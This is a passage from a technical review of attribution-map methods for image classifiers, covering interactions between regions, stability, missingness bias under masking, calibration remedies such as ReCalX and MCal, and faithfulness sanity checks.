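RISE gives each eye a score of 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The second score is lower because only half of the masks that show one eye also show the other, so the output averages 0.5. An irrelevant region such as the grass scores 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so each eye scores 0.2 higher than the grass in both. Software that stretches every map over the same range of colours would therefore draw identical pictures.

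Ancona and colleagues describe the general problem using a property they call sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n regions, their scores add up to the drop from hiding the whole set. When either eye suffices, the property requires each eye to score zero for n = 1 but the two scores to add up to 0.8 for n = 2, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied have the property for every n only if the classifier behaves like a linear model.

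One extra number would separate the two classifiers. The interaction between the eyes is

f(A and B) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither),

which is −0.8 when either eye suffices and +0.8 when the classifier needs both. But a photograph divided into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches, as well as all the larger groups, and a heat map has no room for them.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

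An attribution map usually reports how strongly the output changed. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, divides that change according to what it meant. The name stands for Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, And Fragility. The method, published in August 2026, compares two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the same dog on two backgrounds. It starts both from the same uninformative image, for example a blur, and reveals them gradually in step. At each stage t, the response is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions:

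r(t) = f(x⁺(t)) − f(x⁻(t)).

The final response, d, is the difference between the fully revealed images. If d is at least as large as a chosen threshold, DECAF counts earlier responses with the same sign as d as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If d is below the threshold, DECAF counts the entire response as fragility, because the classifier reacted earlier to something that made almost no difference in the end. Evidence, contradiction and fragility always add up to the total response, which ignores signs.

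Suppose that the responses at three equally weighted stages are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. The total response is their average absolute value, 0.2, made up of 0.133 evidence and 0.067 contradiction. If the last response were 0.01 and the threshold 0.02, all of it would be fragility.

You audited 72 classifiers, 24 existing and 48 trained for the audit, on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in which researchers have replaced the backgrounds and kept the objects. You tested separately whether each classifier depended on the background, switched to the class that matched a new background, or changed its prediction under blur, noise and similar corruption although the background made little final difference. You then compared 8,289 matched pairs of cases from 32 of the classifiers. The cases in each pair had almost the same total response but different behaviour. The largest of the three components agreed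 with an observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the total response alone.

The gap overstates the components' advantage. A single total cannot favour any of the three behaviours, so 35.0% is close to chance. Some of the agreement also follows from the definitions, because the test counted a case as fragile only if the final difference was below 0.02, the same threshold that DECAF used. In a broader comparison within narrow ranges of total response, the components identified the behaviours with an average score of 0.677, compared with 0.517 for the total response, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

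The audit's most useful finding for this question comes from changing only how the images were revealed, while keeping the classifiers and final images fixed. In one version, the whole image sharpened gradually. In the other, it appeared patch by patch on an 8 by 8 grid. The patch version raised the total response by nearly 80%, but evidence barely changed. Contradiction rose by about as much as the total, and fragility more than quadrupled.

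The path also affected comparisons between classifiers. You's rankings of the classifiers by total response to the background had a correlation of only 0.17 or 0.26 between the two paths, depending on the kind of background swap. Rankings by evidence had correlations of 0.86 and 0.77. An analyst looking for the classifier that depends least on backgrounds could therefore choose a different one just by revealing the images differently. Measuring evidence instead of total response would reduce that risk.

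DECAF does not explain why a response is fragile, and its results still depend on the threshold, the path and the pair of images. With nine stages, comparing one pair takes 18 model runs, and mapping 16 patches takes 153.

### Tiny changes to the image

A map can also change when all the settings stay the same and the image changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. If e(x) is the map for image x, they measured its instability as the largest value of

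‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over images x′ close to x. A large value means that a small change to the image can cause a large change to the map.

Adding faint random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, barely changed the probability of the predicted digit but dramatically changed the LIME and occlusion maps. In a search for the most damaging small change to each of 100 digits, every method was vulnerable, and LIME was among the worst. The same search on photographs took so much computation that it covered only a few. In one example, the probability of "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 and the photograph looked almost identical, but the gradient saliency maps were very different.

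These searches find the worst case, which may be much worse than ordinary camera noise. LIME's result also mixes several kinds of instability. New noise can move the superpixel boundaries, and two LIME runs on exactly the same image can differ if the software draws new masks.

An explanation should change if the classifier starts using something else, so stability is not always desirable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a classifier may want to see every influence, including unstable ones, while someone who wants to learn about the objects in the photographs needs an explanation based on features the classifier uses consistently.

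Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, extended this objection by showing that a network can give two nearly identical inputs the same label while its internal activations differ greatly. To measure stability, they therefore proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the activations or output scores instead of the change in the input. They tested seven methods this way on tabular data about credit, bail and income. None was completely stable, but SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable.

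Some of the instability comes from the classifier. Bansal and colleagues added random noise to photographs and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation was about 36 times as high for networks trained to withstand tiny malicious changes as for standard networks. This training also lowered ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 56.3%. It did not make LIME consistently more stable, probably because the training covers tiny changes to pixels, while LIME replaces whole superpixels.

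### Why gradients are noisy

A function can be almost smooth and still have a wildly varying slope. Take a classifier with a single input x and the output

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, so a graph of it looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. But the exact slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Changing x by about 0.003 can move the slope from one extreme to the other. A gradient map shows the exact slope of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel.

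Many image classifiers have a similar problem because they are built from units such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs on unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of a vast number of linear pieces. The output is continuous where two pieces meet, but the slope can jump. The gradient can also be close to zero for an important pixel if the output has levelled off, as the probability of "dog" may when plenty of the dog is visible.

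SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the noise by averaging. It makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εₙ),

where each εₙ is random noise with standard deviation σ. In the one-input example, noise with σ = 0.005 spreads the copies over several ripples, and the average slope approaches 1 as the number of copies grows. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad's default, the typical error is still about 1, as large as the slope itself. With 800 copies, it is about 0.25. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

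With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the classifier's average output over noisy versions of the image, which is a different function from the classifier itself. This is useful if the ripples are irrelevant, but if one of them determines the classification, SmoothGrad removes what an analyst needs to see. How much it removes depends on σ, and Bansal and colleagues found that the maps for standard networks were highly sensitive to it.

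More worryingly, they also found that as they increased the number of copies to 800, the SmoothGrad maps for a standard ResNet50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of the specially trained version, which is a different classifier. Smoothing may have uncovered features that both networks use, or it may have erased real differences between them, and a cleaner map is not enough to tell which.

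SmoothGrad was the most stable method in the tests on tabular data, but it ranked image regions no better than chance. You compared its maps, made with 16 noisy copies of each image, with the measured effects of changing parts of the image. The average rank correlation was −0.045 on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with known parts, and −0.015 on ImageNet. SmoothGrad measures the effect of small changes, so its maps need not predict the effect of removing a region, though many people would read them that way.

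### Verifying every small change

Sampling tests only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to an image. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) introduces EVA, a method that avoids sampling by calculating limits on the classifier's output. EVA lets every pixel change by up to a small amount, ε. Verification software carries the range of possible values through the network layer by layer and returns a lower and an upper limit on the score for each class. The true scores always lie within these limits, although the limits may be wider than necessary.

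EVA takes the highest possible score of any rival class and subtracts the lowest possible score of the predicted class. Call the result V(B), where B is the set of all allowed changes. If V(B) is below zero, no allowed change can make a rival class win. EVA then holds region u fixed, lets all the other pixels change, and repeats the calculation:

EVA(u) = V(B) − V(Bᵤ),

where Bᵤ is the set of changes that leave u alone. A region is important if fixing it makes the classification much harder to overturn.

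EVA guarantees that its limits cover every change in B, and it has no random seed, but its importance scores may not be exact. V is an upper limit, and the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. If the true values were 0.5 and 0.2 and the limits were 0.9 and 0.8, EVA would give the region a score of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Tighter limits produced better maps in tests on MNIST, where the deletion score improved from 0.148 with the loosest calculation to 0.089 with the tightest. The scores also cover only small changes to pixels, so they may not match the effect of hiding a dog's face completely.

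EVA is fast on small images, taking 1.29 seconds to explain 500 MNIST digits, compared with 2.26 seconds for RISE. But the tighter calculations were impractical for the ImageNet classifier, so Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues used a hybrid. They sampled altered photographs to estimate the range of activations in a late layer, and applied verification only to the rest of the network. The sampled range can miss extreme values, so the guarantee no longer holds. The hybrid was also slower than RISE, taking 6,454 seconds to explain 100 photographs, compared with 1,215 seconds.

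### Certificates of stability

Another kind of guarantee limits how much the map itself can change. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves such a limit for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. If two images are a distance h apart, their maps differ by at most

h · G/(2σ),

where G is the largest gradient of the classifier and σ is the amount of noise. The limit does not grow with the number of pixels. Doubling the noise halves it, but the map then describes the classifier's average behaviour over a wider range of noisy images. The proof concerns the exact average over the noise, and an analyst who uses 50 copies adds random error to it.

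*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) gives a probabilistic bound on how much explanations differ between nearby inputs. If a classifier's output usually changes by no more than L times the distance between two nearby inputs, their exact Shapley values usually differ by no more than λ times that distance. For Euclidean distance and d input features, λ = 2√d · L. Similar bounds hold for RISE and for methods that remove one feature at a time.

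This guarantee is weak for large images. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a standard ImageNet input is a feature, λ is about 776 times L. Analysts also have to establish how smooth the classifier is before using the result. The theorem covers exact Shapley values, so it doesn't account for the sampling noise in the estimates that analysts compute in practice.

Even proof that a map is completely stable would not show that it is correct. A method that returned the same blank map for every image would be completely stable. A method that always marked the centre of the photograph would be too, and its maps would often look convincing.

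### Smallest sufficient sets of pixels

Formal methods can also search for a set of pixels whose values guarantee that the classifier returns the same class, however the other pixels change within an allowed range. The set is minimal if removing any pixel would break the guarantee.

Minimal sets can distinguish the two classifiers in the dog example. If either eye suffices, A and B each form a minimal set alone. If the classifier needs both eyes, the only minimal set contains both. But a user who receives only the set containing A would not learn that B alone also suffices, so a full explanation may have to list many sets.

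Finding these sets takes a lot of computation. A simple method removes one pixel at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction is still guaranteed. For an MNIST digit, that takes up to 784 checks, each of which can be difficult for a large network. The result depends on the order of removal, and finding the smallest possible set is even harder. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues note that early methods of this kind worked only on inputs with few features and on shallow networks. Later researchers made the search easier by grouping pixels into bundles or by replacing the classifier with a simpler local model. But bundling means choosing regions again, and a guarantee about a simpler model may not hold for the original.

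The guarantee can also be stricter than the analyst needs. It covers every allowed combination of values for the remaining pixels, including patterns no camera would record. A minimal set may therefore include pixels needed only to rule out those patterns, and a reader could easily mistake them for features the classifier relies on in real photographs.

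## What does a classifier do with an image that has parts hidden?

VGG19, a standard ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a bird "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, with a probability of 0.44. In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) replaced part of the photograph with random colours. The probability fell to 0.19 when they replaced the bird, and to 0.16 when they replaced an area of background instead. A map of these drops would therefore mark the background as more important than the bird.

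Yi and colleagues concluded that the background did not matter to the network. In their view, the probability fell because a patch of random colours made the image out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any photograph in the training data.

### Two causes of one drop

Covering a region removes the evidence it contained and also adds something new to the image. The drop in the output combines both effects. To separate them, an analyst needs to know what the classifier would output if the content of the region were simply unknown. Yi and colleagues define this as the average output over everything that might plausibly have been there. If f*(S) is that average when only the regions in S are known, then

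f(x) − f(π(x,S)) = [f(x) − f*(S)] + [f*(S) − f(π(x,S))].

The difference f(x) − f*(S) measures the lost evidence, and f*(S) − f(π(x,S)) measures the effect of the fill-in. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for systematic shifts in predictions caused by the fill-in.

To estimate f*(S), Yi and colleagues trained a second network to predict an 8 by 8 patch from the pixels around it. They filled each patch with several of this network's predictions in turn and averaged the classifier's outputs. With these fill-ins, replacing the background made little difference, and the map highlighted the bird. Nearly all of the original 0.28 drop therefore seems to have come from the random colours.

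This is good evidence of missingness bias, but it does not prove that the network ignored the background. If the bird had been standing on snow and the network had used the snow, the second network would probably have replaced one patch of snow with another, so the evidence would still have been there. Yi and colleagues note that a patch receives a high score only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings.

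The effect can be much larger than in the bird photograph. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a ResNet-50 that gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered that probability to 0.391. Greying out background regions while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003.

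A standard classifier always outputs a prediction, because its probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes must add up to one for any input, including a photograph covered in black squares. Some of those classes contain objects that look a lot like black squares.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues measured missingness bias in two ImageNet networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a complete rectangle of pixels. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which divides the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes a code for the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens.

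The transformer therefore does not need replacement pixels for a hidden patch. Jain and colleagues removed a patch from ViT-S by dropping its token after adding the position code, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions. For ResNet-50, they painted the same patch black. They did this on 10,000 photographs, removing more and more patches in random order, most important first, or least important first. They ranked the patches by importance using a gradient saliency map, which they described as only a rough guide.

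ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly in all three orders, even when the least important patches were removed first. With half the patches blacked out at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Lost evidence alone would not explain this, because the ImageNet classes are about equally common and a missing patch is not evidence of a crossword puzzle. ViT-S's predictions remained spread almost evenly over the classes.

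Jain and colleagues also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close each new prediction was to the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually related to the old one. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

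Other fill colours, random noise and superpixels gave similar results, although very large patches caused less bias. In a further experiment on 21,634 photographs of people and other objects, blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's predictions about the other objects more than dropping the same areas changed ViT-S's. An analyst testing whether a network relies on people to recognise a bicycle could mistake the effect of a black rectangle for the effect of removing a person.

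The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too. ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens instead reduced the bias further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

### LIME maps in eight colours

To test how the bias affects explanations, Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill-in colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the patches that the two maps ranked highest. ResNet-50's maps agreed little more than random maps would. The maps for ViT-S with dropped tokens agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens leaves no fill-in colour to vary, so their agreement is not evidence that they were correct.

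The next experiment was like the deletion test, but it measured how often the prediction changed instead of how far the probability fell. Jain and colleagues compared four sets of rankings for each network: the network's own LIME maps, LIME maps from an identical network trained from a different random start, LIME maps from the other type of network, and random rankings. For ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. Optimised masks in the style of Fong and Vedaldi also did no better than random rankings.

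For ViT-S, the network's own maps worked best, followed by its twin's. The random rankings and the maps for ResNet-50 changed few predictions.

The test of ResNet-50's LIME maps also used black patches, so its results have the same bias as the maps. Removing almost any set of patches changed the prediction, so an analyst could not have used the test to distinguish a good map from a useless one. The result therefore does not prove that the maps were random.

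These experiments used networks from 2022 or earlier, but later studies have found the same problem in other classifiers and proposed several remedies. These either make the altered image more like the classifier's training images or correct the classifier's response to it.

### Blur

A blurred region keeps its colours and rough shapes, so it looks less strange than a black square. Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced missingness bias in ResNet-50 but did not eliminate it. They could also still roughly tell the class of some completely blurred photographs.

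Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence of the hidden object remains after each type of fill-in. They covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and tested whether Inception-v3, another standard network, still identified the species. For the inpainted images, a generative network filled the covered area to match its surroundings.

| Fill-in for the bird | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
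| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur was the least effective at hiding the bird. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the classifiers still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32. Classifiers can still use what remains after blurring, so a blur-based map can underestimate a region's importance.

Accuracy can fall because the bird is gone or because the noise confuses the network. The table doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that noise is the best fill-in. Grey and noise also left the bird's outline visible, and some correct predictions may have come from the background.

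### Generated content

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tested eight ways of choosing a fill-in colour for LIME, such as the region's average colour, the average of its neighbours and black. For one photograph of a plaster, the plaster was not the most important region in any of the eight maps. LIME has trouble when the fill-in looks like the original region, or when the region's outline reveals what was there.

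Lindl and colleagues' method, LILI, fills the hidden superpixels with LaMa, a fairly small inpainting network. LILI did identify the plaster. They also measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the activations that real and altered images produce in a late layer of a network, in this case the same type of network they were explaining. A lower score means more realistic images. LaMa scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for average colours. DeepFill, an older inpainting network, scored 56.5, so generated content can be less realistic than plain colour.

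A realistic image may still contain the evidence that the analyst meant to remove. An inpainting network that perfectly restored every hidden object would get an excellent score for realism and produce a blank map. LaMa came close to this with a photograph of rose hips, rebuilding each fruit from a thin rim that the superpixels had left uncovered. Extending each hidden region by eight pixels solved the problem in this case, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. But extended regions overlap their neighbours, so a region's score can include some of its neighbour's effect.

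Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, describe a trade-off in how the hidden parts of an image are filled in. Crude fill-ins can make unimportant regions look important, while generated ones can do the opposite because they tend to resemble what they replace. They instead use "knockoffs", which are designed to be realistic but as unrelated as possible to the original content. They tested these only on handwritten digits, where realistic replacements are much easier to produce than in photographs.

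Inpainting also becomes harder as the hidden area grows, and LIME hides about half of the image at a time. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used DeepFill to generate the background, DeepFill added feathers and beaks to the scenery. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a larger image generator, to turn part of a photograph into the classifier's second choice of class. Stable Diffusion could not reproduce some fine-grained ImageNet classes, and when more than half of the image was missing, it often just added another object. Lindl and colleagues avoided this type of generator because it is too slow to produce the 1,000 altered images that LIME usually needs.

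Generated content is most convincing when the analyst has a specific alternative in mind. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical studies in which researchers replaced tumours or lesions with realistic healthy tissue. This comparison suits the question of whether a classifier would respond differently to the same scan without the lesion. A photograph with its upper left corner removed has no such obvious alternative, so the map depends partly on what the generator produces.

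### Retraining and dropping patches

Another approach is to train the classifier on masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches removed from every training image, which took about 20 hours per network on four graphics processors. After retraining, ResNet-50 kept its predictions through the removal of many more patches, and the removal test could distinguish its LIME maps from random ones. Retraining barely changed ViT-S, so they argued that analysts can explain a transformer without retraining it if they drop the tokens for the hidden patches.

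But a map of the retrained ResNet-50 describes a different network from the original. Training on half-hidden photographs may teach a network to use several parts of an object where the original relied on one. If the original recognised dogs by their snouts alone, the new map might not show that weakness.

Dropping tokens does not change the network's parameters, but it works only on transformers and only if the analyst can modify how the model runs. It also removes whole patches, so when a superpixel covered part of a patch, Jain and colleagues removed slightly more of the image than they intended. It does not work with masks found by gradient descent, because finding them requires fading a patch gradually.

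Researchers have continued to recommend discarding tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that this can be done without causing missingness bias. Results on medical images, described below, cast doubt on that claim.

### Adjusting confidence to the amount hidden

A classifier's probabilities can be wrong on masked images even when its top prediction is reasonable. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies of the classes. For example, about 70% of the photographs to which it gives a 0.7 probability of "bee" should show bees. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that common classifiers are poorly calibrated on the masked images that explanation methods use. Their remedy, ReCalX, builds on temperature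 scaling, a standard technique.

Temperature scaling divides the raw score zₖ of every class k by the same number T before converting the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

With two classes that score 2 and 0, the leading class has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. A higher temperature makes the classifier less confident but never changes the order of the classes. ReCalX uses a different temperature for each level of masking:

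1. Divide the possible share of hidden regions into equal levels, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. For each level, mask labelled photographs at random. Decker and colleagues used 200 photographs and ten masked copies of each.
3. Choose the temperature that gives the correct classes the highest probabilities, as measured by the average of −log p.
4. When making a map, use the temperature that matches the share of each image that is hidden.

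The table shows the largest calibration error at any masking level when zeros replace the hidden regions. The error is zero if the probabilities match the true frequencies. SigLIP classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions.

| Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature, set on whole images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
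| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Correcting the ViT with a single temperature made its error worse, because a correction that suits whole photographs may not suit masked ones. Most of the classifiers became less reliable as more of the image was hidden, but ResNet50 was least reliable when only a little was hidden. Blur greatly reduced the uncorrected errors of the other three classifiers but left ResNet50's at 0.416.

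### What calibration can and cannot fix

Decker and colleagues derived a formula for how calibration errors affect explanations of a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset. They define the predictive power of a set of regions, v(S), as the reduction in the classifier's average error when those regions are visible instead of hidden. If the error for each image is −log of the probability of the correct class, then

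v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S, Y) − CE(f_S).

f_∅ is the classifier's output when everything is hidden, and D measures how far that output is from P_Y, the true frequencies of the classes. I(f_S, Y) is the mutual information between the classifier's output on the masked image and the correct class, or how much the output reveals about the class. CE(f_S) is the calibration error. The formula holds for fill-ins such as black, which make every fully hidden image identical, but not for blur, because a fully blurred photograph still contains information about its class.

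D is the same for every set of regions, so it does not affect their ranking, but calibration error (CE) can change it. Suppose the outputs for two sets of regions contain 1.0 and 0.8 units of information about the class and have calibration errors of 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting the errors leaves 0.6 and 0.7, which puts the less informative set first. ReCalX reduces CE to almost zero, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how much information the outputs contain about the class.

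The formula also shows that ReCalX can correct misplaced confidence but not confusion between classes. If black squares make a classifier predict "crossword puzzle" for a flatworm, its output reveals less about the correct class, so I(f_S, Y) falls. Changing the temperature, as ReCalX does, can make the wrong prediction less confident but cannot change it to "flatworm".

For the map of a single image, Decker and colleagues proved a weaker result. Let φ be the map and φ* the map that a perfectly calibrated classifier would give. With probability at least 1 − δ,

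(1/d) · ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2 · CE_max + √(8 log(1/δ)),

where CE_max is the largest calibration error under any mask. At δ = 0.05, the square root is about 4.9. ReCalX reduces 2 · CE_max for ResNet50 from 0.84 to 0.03, so the whole bound falls only from about 5.7 to 4.9.

Even a bound of 4.9 is too large to be useful. A Shapley value based on probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, so the average squared difference between two such values can never exceed 4. With perfect calibration, the bound would drop below 4 only at a confidence level below about 86%. The theorem therefore gives practically no guarantee for a single photograph, and the case for ReCalX on individual maps depends on experiments.

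In those experiments, Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to 200 photographs and measured how much the maps changed. Lower sensitivity means a more stable map. These are the results for ResNet50 with zeros as the fill-in:

| Method | Average sensitivity, before → after | Maximum sensitivity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.349 → 1.190 | 1.914 → 1.595 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.434 → 1.364 | 2.873 → 2.143 |
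| Removing one region at a time | 0.965 → 0.825 | 1.247 → 1.025 |

Recalibrating ResNet50 with ReCalX removed 97% of its maximum calibration error but reduced the average sensitivity of its explanation maps by only 5% to 15%. Poor calibration therefore causes some of the maps' instability, but most of it must have other causes.

An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared the maps with records of which parts of the photographs people considered important. For DenseNet, ReCalX raised the rank correlation between Shapley values and the human records from 0.164 to 0.240. The LIME maps improved less, from 0.193 to 0.210. These gains make the maps look more sensible, but a classifier may not use the same parts of an image as people.

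### Correcting the predictions themselves

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as containing a tumour. When they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the transformer changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Temperature scaling cannot correct this because it never changes which class scores highest.

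Their method, MCal, can. It takes the list z of raw scores for a masked image and calculates corrected scores

z′ = Wz + b,

where W is a table of numbers that lets each class's score affect every other class's, and b is a list of fixed adjustments. If masking tends to raise the score for "healthy", for example, b can lower it. Sridhar and colleagues choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the classifier's own prediction for the unmasked one. They recommend a separate correction for each masking level.

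The brain scans fall into four classes, so W and b together contain only 4² + 4 = 20 numbers for each correction, and fitting them took at most five seconds. The fitting procedure always finds the best correction of this form for the training data. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers, and a correction fitted to a small set of images could fail on new ones. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler W for such cases.

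Researchers compared MCal with other remedies for the bias that masking causes, using a vision transformer fine-tuned for three kinds of medical image. They counted how often the classifier predicted each class with and without masking, and measured the bias as the difference between the two distributions.

| Remedy | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black patches) | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
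| Average colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention masking | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| One temperature | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MCal | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

MCal greatly reduced the bias on all three datasets and beat retraining on two. Part of its advantage came from using a separate correction for each masking level. With only one correction for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

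Attention masking blocks a transformer's remaining patches from using the hidden ones, with practically the same effect as dropping tokens. It reduced missingness bias by 12% on chest X-rays and 18% on breast tissue, but increased it by 19% on brain scans. This seriously weakens the claim that dropping tokens avoids the bias. An incomplete set of patches may also be an unusual input for a transformer trained only on complete sets.

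The measure is flawed because it also counts some reasonable changes, such as a good classifier predicting "no tumour" more often when the mask hides the tumour. But attention masking and black patches remove the same evidence, so this flaw does not explain why attention masking did so little better. The results also fit Jain and colleagues' finding that a transformer with blacked-out patches was already much less biased than ResNet-50. Their evidence for using transformers is stronger than their evidence for dropping tokens.

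Sridhar and colleagues also report that MCal improved LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans. With MCal, keeping only the highest-ranked regions preserved more of the classifier's original confidence. That test favours MCal, since they fitted MCal to recover the original prediction from partly hidden images.

### Is it still the same classifier?

An analyst wants to explain the classifier that people actually use, but any remedy that retrains it or recalibrates its outputs may change how it behaves.

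The objection is strongest against retraining, which changes the network's parameters and possibly the features it relies on. ReCalX changes much less. It preserves the ranking of the classes for every image, so the classifier's top prediction never changes.

But maps depend on differences between probabilities, and ReCalX does change those. Suppose a classifier gives two classes scores of 2 and 0 for a whole photograph, and the same scores after the analyst hides half of it. If ReCalX sets the temperature to 1 for whole images and 2 for half-hidden ones, the leading class's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The map would then include a drop of 0.15 that the original classifier never produced. The lower probability is more accurate, as Decker and colleagues would reply, but it describes how confident the classifier should have been rather than how confident it was.

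MCal goes further because it can change the ranking of the classes. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier, although its accuracy stayed about the same or improved in their tests. In effect, an MCal map shows which regions help recover the original prediction after a learned correction is applied to the classifier's scores. A region could look useful because the correction makes better use of the scores than the classifier did.

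An uncorrected map describes the original classifier, but on images full of black squares that it will probably never encounter in use. A recalibrated map is probably the better guide to which regions contain evidence that the classifier can detect. An auditor who needs to know what the original classifier will output should also keep the uncorrected scores, and should use realistic images to check any region that is important only after correction.

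The auditor also has to consider who built the classifier, because a developer can exploit its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to mislead an explanation method.

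## Do the maps show what the classifier uses?

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the classifier uses, whether or not it looks right to a person. Researchers rarely know the true importance of every region, so they usually have to test maps indirectly. They can scramble the classifier's weights and see whether the map changes, remove the regions that the map ranks highest, or build images in which only one feature identifies the class.

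These tests can contradict each other even when nobody makes a mistake. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss sufficiency, which measures whether the marked regions alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether removing them destroys it. Suppose an explanation marks the left eye in the invented photograph of a dog, where either eye is enough for the classifier. The probability of "dog" is 0.9 whether we keep only that eye or remove it, so the explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two tests check different claims about the classifier, and that anyone who uses one has to justify choosing that claim.

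### Scrambling the classifier

A map that stays the same after someone replaces a network's parameters with random numbers cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they randomised a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

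Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed. Guided BackProp, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided BackProp's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. Both failing methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

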